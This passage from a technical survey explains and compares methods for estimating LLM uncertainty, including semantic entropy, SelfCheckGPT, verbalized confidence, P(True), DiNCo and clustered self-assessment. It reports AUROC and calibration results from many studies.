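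The *number of semantic sets* is the number of groups, here three. It ignores their sizes. *Semantic entropy* takes the sizes into account. In its count-based form, $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the ten answers, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If eight answers had meant Canberra, one Sydney and one Melbourne, the entropy would be 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64 nats.

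| Measure | Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | Groups of 8, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Number of semantic sets | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. An entropy of 0 doesn't establish that the model is certain, because an answer it gives 5% of the time will be absent from ten samples with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60.

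The probability-weighted form requires white-box access. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group $C_i$ and divides by the total over all groups:

$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} P(s \mid x)}$$

These values then replace $p_i$ in the entropy formula. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers to a question about the capital of France. "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33 when the first two answers are grouped together.

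The division and the weighting come from Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 version. The 2023 formula was a plain average of $-\ln P(C_i \mid x)$ over the groups, so a group with one answer counted as much as a group with nine. Farquhar and colleagues also introduced the count-based form, because GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable at the time, and found that it performed about as well as the weighted form.

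### Similarity by degrees

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision even when answers are only partly alike. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another. Lin and colleagues therefore use the entailment model's probability directly as a similarity between 0 and 1. They treat the $m$ answers as points in a network and weight the link between answers $j$ and $k$ by $w_{jk}$, the average of the similarities in the two directions.

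Their *degree* score for an answer is its average similarity to all the samples, itself included:

$$C_{\text{Deg}}(x, s_j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{jk}$$

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, this equals answer agreement, which is 0.6 for Canberra. The corresponding uncertainty score for the question is one minus the average of all the weights, which is 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54 for groups of 6, 3 and 1, and 0.34 for groups of 8, 1 and 1.

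A second measure turns the number of semantic sets into a continuous quantity. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix whose smallest eigenvalues indicate how the network splits into clusters:

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k), \qquad L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

Here $W$ holds the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight. If all similarities are 0 or 1, the sum equals the number of sets. For two answers with similarity $s$, it is $2/(1+s)$, which is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.33 if $s$ is 0.5. In Lin and colleagues' examples, ten answers naming the rock group of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters scored slightly above 2, while ten answers about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6. A third measure, *eccentricity*, is an answer's distance from the average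 position, using the eigenvectors of the same matrix as coordinates.

In their 2023 tests, with 20 samples per question, the graph measures usually beat the number of sets and often beat semantic entropy. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 85.3% for degree, 79.2% for semantic entropy and 78.8% for the number of sets. Random scores would give 61.2% and a perfect ranking 87.0%. For LLaMA 2 on the same questions, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 94.0% against about 93% for the graph measures. For GPT-3.5 on CoQA, the number of sets barely beat random scores (80.7% against 79.8%), while the graph measures reached about 89%.

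The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph measure. Measuring similarity by entailment worked better than measuring it by the absence of contradiction. For example, one model, asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These answers do not contradict each other, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score was low even though most of the answers were poor.

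In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) extend the approach by arranging the sampled answers in a tree of nested groups and computing an entropy over the tree. Two clusters may contain different versions of the same solution, in which case the model is less uncertain than the number of clusters suggests. They prove that a tree with a single level can reproduce semantic entropy for any grouping, and they report better results than existing methods across 24 combinations of models and datasets.

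### How well the scores predicted errors

Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, using about 8,000 questions each from CoQA and TriviaQA. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA, beating ordinary entropy over strings on both. Using only the number of sets gave AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.79. This count worked fairly well on TriviaQA, where wrongly answered questions produced 3.89 sets on average and correctly answered ones 1.89. On CoQA the averages were only 1.77 and 1.27, so many questions must have had the same count, which cannot rank one answer as less reliable than another.

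Low sampling temperatures produced answers too similar to reveal much, while high temperatures reduced accuracy. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on TriviaQA. The grading was crude by later standards, since an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a low threshold. The results were similar under other overlap criteria, but a wrong answer that shares words with the right one can pass any of them.

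Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024. They used six chat models from 2023, of the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and 400 test questions from each of five datasets on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Each model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 graded, and ten more at temperature 1 for the entropy. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was:

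| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The averages for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But the researchers made some questions harder by withholding the source passages that come with some of the datasets, because the models made too few errors when they could read them. They also asked for full sentences, which can vary in wording much more than short answers.

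For short answers, grouping by meaning may add very little. Gabriel and Wang tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. Agreement over ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.793 when they matched answers by meaning and 0.791 when they matched the strings. A white-box score from a single answer did slightly better, at 0.820. It measures how concentrated the probabilities are among the 100 most likely candidates for the answer's first meaningful token. That token often determines which name the model gives, so its probabilities already reflect much of the later disagreement. The score's advantage over agreement by meaning was statistically significant in only three of six settings, but it doesn't require ten extra answers.

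### Checking a longer text

Two sampled biographies of the same person can differ in every sentence without contradicting each other, because one covers her family and the other her career. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore score each sentence separately. The model writes the passage at temperature 0 and then 20 more passages at temperature 1. A program checks how well each sentence of the first passage fits the other 20, in one of five ways:

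- The *BERTScore* version finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages one minus the similarity.
- The *question-answering* version turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the samples lead to a different choice.
- The *n-gram* version builds a simple word-frequency model from the passages. In its best form, it scores a sentence by its rarest word.
- The *NLI* version (for natural language inference, another name for testing entailment) averages the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
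- The *prompt* version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 14 of 20 samples fail to support scores 0.7.

The NLI version leaves out the neutral class. If $z_e$ and $z_c$ are the entailment model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, the sentence's score is the average over the $N$ samples of

$$\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

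The prompt version instead counts a sample that omits the fact as not supporting it, so a true but obscure detail can score badly.

Manakul and colleagues tested the methods on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that they had GPT-3 write. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and equals the base rate for random scores.

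| Method | All errors | Major errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 83.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-3's least likely token | 87.5% | 35.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6% | 41.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4% | 53.2% |

The first column makes the methods look better than they are because 73% of the sentences contained an error. The second column is a harder test because it counts only sentences that were wrong throughout and excludes passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely. The prompt version was still clearly the best, although on average nearly half of the sentences it flagged were not major errors. Its score rose to 65.3% when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. A model's own samples are therefore a useful substitute for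 a source, but they work less well.

Farquhar and colleagues split biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. The method's weakness was that the questions sometimes missed the obvious content of a claim.

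### Errors that repeat

All of these methods give high confidence to a wrong answer that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such answers are. They call a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning as it, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise. They counted both kinds on TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ, for Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion.

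Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. The counts depend on the sampling settings, since a higher temperature would probably produce a different answer in some of the self-consistent cases.

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set in which all the errors were inconsistent and another in which all were self-consistent, with equal numbers of errors in each. A *probe* is a small classifier that they trained to predict errors from the model's internal states. The ranges cover all four models and both datasets:

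| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy went from the best training-free method to the worst, but this follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples for a wrong answer fall into one group, its count-based entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. If scores used only these counts, a correct answer could tie with it but never rank as more certain, so AUROC would be at most 0.5. Two of the eight measured values are slightly higher, at 0.52 and 0.54, so the scores in the test cannot have been based only on counts over the same groups. The drop for the other detectors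 is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Even a probe with access to the model's internal states had more trouble separating these errors from correct answers.

When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, a different model may not share the error, which is one reason to use a second model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

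*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models six times on each of 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in 136 families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of being right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each prompt, averaged 85.8%.

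If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would get all 16 tries at a prompt right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because failures cluster on particular prompts. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results. Repeated sampling should expose many of the mixed cases. It can expose the consistent failures only if the wrong answers differ, and the pass rates do not show whether they do.

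The share of errors that persist across repeated tries varies a lot between models. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable of the 18, had a 2.5% chance of failing at least one of four tries at a prompt and a 2.1% chance of failing all four, so its remaining errors were mostly persistent. For GPT-6.2 Sol, which ranked second, the chances were 4.2% and 1.6%. Errors therefore do not clearly become more persistent towards the top of the ranking. The tasks are also unusual, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

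Persistent failures were often specific to one prompt. Each of the top 12 models failed on only one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, and solved the other three on every try. Rewording a question might therefore reveal some errors that repeating it does not.

### Questions with several correct answers

Samples can also disagree because a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 sampled answers, 6 are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. Agreement for acetaminophen is only 0.3, although 90% of the samples are correct. If the two wrong answers match each other, semantic entropy is 0.90, the same as in the Canberra example, where 40% of the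 samples were wrong.

To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Many have the form "Name one person who received this award between these years", so widening the range of years adds correct answers while the question stays otherwise the same. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent, with every score converted to a confidence:

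| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Answer agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Agreement among repeated answers fell even as the questions got easier. It dropped by 15.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B and 5.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models can produce more of the correct answers, so their responses alternate among them. P(True) was steadier because it scores one proposed answer at a time, though it was far too high throughout.

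The damage to ranking was smaller. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.802 on questions with a single correct answer to 0.753 on an equal mix of all four question types, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 to 0.725. Users can ignore the problem if they know that every question has one correct answer, but open-ended requests for an example or a recommendation usually have many.

To address this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled answers instead of measuring how well they agree. If a model gives acetaminophen a probability of 0.5 and ibuprofen 0.4, its confidence is 0.9. The method needs white-box access, and it raised AUROC on the full mix only slightly, to 0.767. It would also assign a confidence of 0.9 to a model that gives the right target of sotorasib a probability of 0.5 and a wrong target 0.4.

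## What does a model reveal when asked about its own answer?

Comparing repeated answers takes several answers per question, and it misses an error that the model makes every time. It is usually cheaper to ask the model how reliable its answer is. The reply may be a *verbalized confidence*, stated in words or as a number, or a verdict on a proposed answer. Six kinds of prompt are common baselines, shown here in shortened wording:

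| Baseline | Example prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" option | "Answer the question. If you don't know, reply 'Not sure'." | A flag |
| Number | "Answer, and rate your confidence from 0 to 1." | A score |
| Several guesses (top-k) | "Give your two best guesses, each with a probability." | A score per guess |
| Reasoning first | "Think step by step, then answer and rate your confidence." | A score |
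| Hedging words | "Answer, then choose one: almost certain, likely, …, almost no chance." | A phrase, mapped to a number |
| P(True) | "Proposed answer: Sydney. Is it (A) True or (B) False?" | The probability of "(A)" |

### What the wording can distort

A "Not sure" option gives a flag instead of a score, so the user can't adjust the threshold. The prompt's wording sets the threshold, and "unless you are certain" leads to more refusals than "if you have no idea". A flag also ranks answers less finely than a score. A flag that covers a share $r$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the correct ones has an AUROC of $1/2 + (r-f)/2$. Flagging half of the wrong answers and a sixth of the correct ones gives 0.67, whereas the ten example scores behind those flags had an AUROC of 0.79. In testing, a model that replies "Not sure" has also given no answer to grade. Asking for the answer first and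 offering the option afterwards avoids this.

The meaning of a model's confidence score depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before any reasoning, which estimates whether the model will answer the question correctly, from confidence stated after the answer, which estimates whether that particular answer is correct.

Asking a model for several guesses is meant to reduce overconfidence by making it generate alternatives. However, the prompt fixes the number of guesses, and nothing ensures that their probabilities are consistent. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) shows an example in which the probabilities of two competing guesses add up to 110%.

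A model that reasons before rating its answer has more to base the rating on, but a mistake in the reasoning can support both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) tests two variants. *Self-probing* asks for the rating in a separate session, where the answer is presented as somebody's proposal. *Multi-step* asks for a confidence in each step and multiplies them, so five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. This lowers the score of arguments with many steps, much as sequence probability lowers the score of long answers.

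Hedging words such as "likely" must be converted to probabilities before their calibration can be measured. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built one conversion table from a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggests. They built another from the model's actual accuracy when it used each phrase on questions with known answers. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, calibration error was 0.306 with the survey table and 0.125 with the accuracy table. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve did not improve (0.503 and 0.492), as one would expect, because each table gives the same probability to any two answers the model calls "likely".

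### P(True), with and without help

P(True) reduces the assessment to a choice between two tokens. The model judges a whole proposed answer, so the score doesn't fall merely because the answer could be worded in many ways. Without white-box access, studies estimate the probability from repeated replies or use a single yes-or-no reply, which again gives only a binary flag.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them only pretrained. With no solved examples in the prompt, the largest model separated correct from incorrect answers well, but its probabilities were mostly near 50% and badly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. Those examples came from the same test as the questions, so this version needs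 labelled answers from the task.

A third version also lists five answers that the model sampled for the same question, labeled as brainstormed ideas, and then asks about one of them. This clearly helped on short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic, but helped less on code and worked mathematics. Combined with the 20 examples, it gave the best Brier scores.

Models of every size had more difficulty classifying their own answers as valid or invalid than classifying answers written by smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between the two classes, or that the model is overconfident about them.

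The same study added an escape option to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by replacing the last choice in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving the model twenty solved examples did not fix this. Unlike "Not sure", "none of the above" asserts that every other listed answer is wrong, but the result still suggests that models may not use an escape option whenever they should.

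These results are old and come from models that few people would use today, but Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined a model trained further on human feedback. Its probabilities for multiple-choice options looked very badly calibrated, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. For a question with two options, that temperature changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14.

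### The 2023 results on stated confidence

Tian and colleagues asked whether chat models state better-calibrated confidence than their probabilities supply. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-3.5:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated answer probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
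| P(True), estimated | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Reasoning first, then a probability | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence often cut the error by half or more relative to the model's estimated probabilities. Several of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so each estimate was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. Most of the gain depended on asking for several guesses. With four guesses the error fell by 55% to 75%, while with one guess it fell by 51% on TriviaQA but only 9% and 14% on the other sets.

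Small changes in procedure affected the results. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its probability in a second reply, the error for one guess on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340. The ranking of answers improved less than calibration did. On TriviaQA, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.869 for the estimated probability and 0.896 for four guesses. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the stated numbers ranked answers worse than agreement did.

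Xiong and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in the same year. They tested models on eight datasets, mostly about reasoning or professional knowledge, such as arithmetic, dates and law. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Averaged over the datasets, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551. GPT-4 did better, with 0.180 and 0.627, but its stated confidence was still a weak detector of wrong answers.

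The two papers are compatible. Tian and colleagues mainly measured whether stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternative on questions of factual recall, and left open whether their results extend to reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues measured whether stated confidence was good enough to detect errors, and included tasks where a model can be wrong even when it knows the relevant facts.

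A better prompt can improve calibration without improving detection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.65 when it answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, the error fell to 0.10, but AUROC also fell, to 0.55. Calibration improved because reasoning raised accuracy towards the model's confidence, which was already high. Agreement among five step-by-step answers had an AUROC of 0.93 on the same problems.

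### Why coarse scores rank poorly

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of GSM8K problems correctly and reported 100% confidence on every problem. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, but its AUROC was 0.5 because its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

Usually the clustering is less complete. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, are the source of the finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 to half of the examples across 12 datasets. The cost of such ties is easy to work out. If a share $a$ of the correct answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones have the same score, then $ab$ of all correct–wrong pairs are ties, and each counts as half. AUROC can then be at most

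$$1 - \frac{ab}{2}$$

If half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect answers received a score of 0.9, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.875. GPT-4's AUROC averaged 0.650, so ties at 0.9 probably explain only part of the weakness. The remaining scores must also have been a poor guide to which answers were right.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried 24 prompts, including some that used follow-up questions, written explanations or the labels "not sure", "sure" and "very sure". The choice of prompt made very little difference to the ranking. Where the researchers could read token probabilities, these probabilities did far better than stated confidence. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, they had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.548 for stated confidence. In 2025, Shrivastava and colleagues asked models which of two questions they were surer of, instead of asking them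 to rate their confidence on a scale.

It is less clear why models tend to report the same few high numbers. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models imitate people, who also tend to express confidence in round, high figures. Wang and Zhang similarly argue that a stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's actual uncertainty.

The problem persisted in at least some newer models. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024. On GSM8K, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and its accuracy was 65.1%, with an AUROC of 0.548. On TriviaQA, its confidence averaged 68.1% and its accuracy was 50.1%, with a more useful AUROC of 0.700. The model's confidence was lower on trivia, which it often got wrong, but its errors in mathematics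 hardly reduced its confidence there.

### Spreading confidence over rival answers

In a more recent fix, Wang, Ma and Liu ask the model for all plausible answers, with probabilities that sum to 1. For open questions, they add "None of the above" to cover every answer not listed. For example, the model might reply "Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05, none of the above 0.10", which gives Canberra a confidence score of 0.60.

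They compared this prompt with two simpler ones on several models. The figures below are for two sets of open questions, HotpotQA and a collection of medical cases:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1: AUROC | ECE | Brier | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, one number | 0.679 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.645 | 0.630 | 0.609 |
| Two guesses | 0.705 | 0.186 | 0.240 | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.539 |
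| Full distribution | 0.718 | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.333 |

The distribution prompt did best on every measure and improved calibration substantially, though calibration was very poor to begin with. Always giving a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would produce a Brier score of about 0.22 for either model. With the distribution prompt, GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than that, and the small Qwen3-4B still did far worse. Training with a reward for accurate confidence narrowed the gaps between the prompts, but the distribution prompt remained the best overall.

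Including "None of the above" as an option helped in this setting. Without it, Qwen3-4B's AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.597 and its calibration error rose from 0.331 to 0.501. This doesn't contradict Kadavath and colleagues' result, because they removed one of the listed answers and required the model to choose "None of the above" when the rest were wrong. Here the option only has to receive some leftover probability.

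Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask a model about each rival answer separately. They start from what they call suggestibility, which means that putting a claim in the prompt can raise a model's confidence in that claim when the model has little information about it. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Each figure is plausible alone, but the two claims can't both be true and the figures add up to 120%.

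Their method, DiNCo, generates rival answers, asks for a confidence $f$ in each one independently, and divides the confidence in the original answer $c_0$ by the total:

$$\text{NVC}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

NVC stands for normalized verbalized confidence. An entailment model supplies the two weights: $w_{\text{unique}}$ shrinks when several rivals mean the same thing, and $w_{\text{contra}}$ shrinks when a rival does not contradict the original answer. If the model gives 0.9 to its answer but also 0.8 and 0.5 to two distinct rivals that contradict it, the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5), or 0.41. If the rivals get confidence near 0, the divisor stays at 1 and the score remains 0.9. DiNCo then averages this score with answer agreement.

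Wang and Stengel-Eskin checked the premise on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B. Total confidence over ten candidate answers was higher, in both mean and median, on the questions that the model got wrong. They then compared DiNCo with other scores, on TriviaQA for Qwen3-8B and on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions, for two commercial models from 2025:

| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | AUROC |
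|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Answer agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Sequence probability | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| DiNCo with token probabilities | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DiNCo from text alone | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

With token probabilities, DiNCo was well calibrated in all three cases. It ranked answers best for Qwen3-8B, but the plain probability of the answer ranked them slightly better for the two commercial models. The text-only version, which matters to users without white-box access, was better calibrated than simple agreement but ranked answers worse. These results therefore give no reason to prefer it to agreement for flagging errors from text alone.

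DiNCo reduced the clustering of scores. On TriviaQA, two randomly chosen answers from Qwen3-8B had different P(True) scores 67% of the time and different DiNCo scores 99.8% of the time. Scores based on agreement among 100 samples differed only 83% of the time.

The two repairs differ on whether the model should see the rival answers together. Wang, Ma and Liu want the model to consider all the answers at once and give them probabilities that sum to 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that a model can meet this requirement by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that signals an error. Their experiments favor asking about each answer separately over asking for a joint list of guesses, but they did not test the full distribution with its leftover option. When Wang, Ma and Liu dropped the sum requirement and rescaled the numbers afterwards, AUROC for GPT-4.1 on open questions fell from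 0.718 to 0.674, so the instruction to produce a coherent distribution apparently does more than make the numbers add up.

### Turning repeated answers into a multiple-choice question

Another way to supply rivals is to take them from repeated sampling. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, build on Kadavath and colleagues' idea of showing the model its other samples, but make the answers compete for probability:

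1. Generate the answer to be assessed and eight further samples.
2. Group answers with compatible meanings, using an entailment model.
3. List one answer from each group as a choice, and add "None of the above".
4. Ask the model to choose, and read the probability of the letter that stands for the assessed answer.

For a question about the capital of Australia, the choices might be (A) Canberra, (B) Sydney, (C) Melbourne and (D) None of the above. If the probability of "A" is 0.85, the confidence score is 0.85. Grouping answers with the same meaning prevents "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" from appearing as separate choices, which could split the probability between them.

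Cao and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine. The ranges below cover all seven models:

| Version | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92–0.94 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Samples not grouped | 0.87–0.91 | 0.74–0.79 |
| No further samples, as in P(True) | 0.74–0.89 | 0.61–0.80 |

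The full method also had lower Brier scores than P(True) in all 14 settings. It beat semantic entropy and the graph measures throughout, and remained competitive with only two extra samples. These are strong results for short factual answers, but the method requires token probabilities, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were pretrained versions without chat training. Later training often worsens calibration, so the results may not carry over to the assistants most people use.

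If every sample repeats the same wrong answer, the method's grouping step leaves only one choice besides "None of the above". The question is then essentially P(True), which was weak on such errors in Tan and colleagues' tests. DiNCo, by contrast, deliberately generates rival answers, even when ordinary sampling would not produce any.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Reasoning models try alternatives and check earlier steps in long written reasoning. If considering alternative answers makes confidence estimates more accurate, this reasoning should help even when the prompt does not ask for alternatives. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. Each model solved a question, assessed its confidence, and picked one of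 ten bands from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures used, which were calibration error, Brier score and AUROC.

Results on TriviaQA show what kind of improvement this was. Each cell gives the non-reasoning model first:

| Pair | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
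| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |

Accuracy barely changed, so better answers do not explain the better calibration. Ranking improved substantially for one pair and slightly for the other two. The difference is partly that the reasoning models used more of the confidence scale. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two bands, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, though it still rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

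Yoon and colleagues attributed the gain to the reasoning itself. When they cut the reasoning off at successive points and asked the model for its confidence, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning grew longer, a trend absent in non-reasoning models. Removing the exploration of alternatives made calibration significantly worse, while telling a model to reason explicitly about its confidence helped only a little. Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt contained examples of this slower style of reasoning.

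In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice tests, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the answer choices. The model's stated confidence tended to be 95% when its own result was among the choices and 85% when it had to pick the nearest one. They call this advantage unearned. A missing result is a real sign of error on such a test, but an open question would not provide that cue.

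Reasoning models still did poorly on the hardest cases. Their AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.59 on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, also have identical published results to three decimals on every dataset. One set is probably a copying error, so the count of 33 may not be exact, although the other four models show the same pattern.

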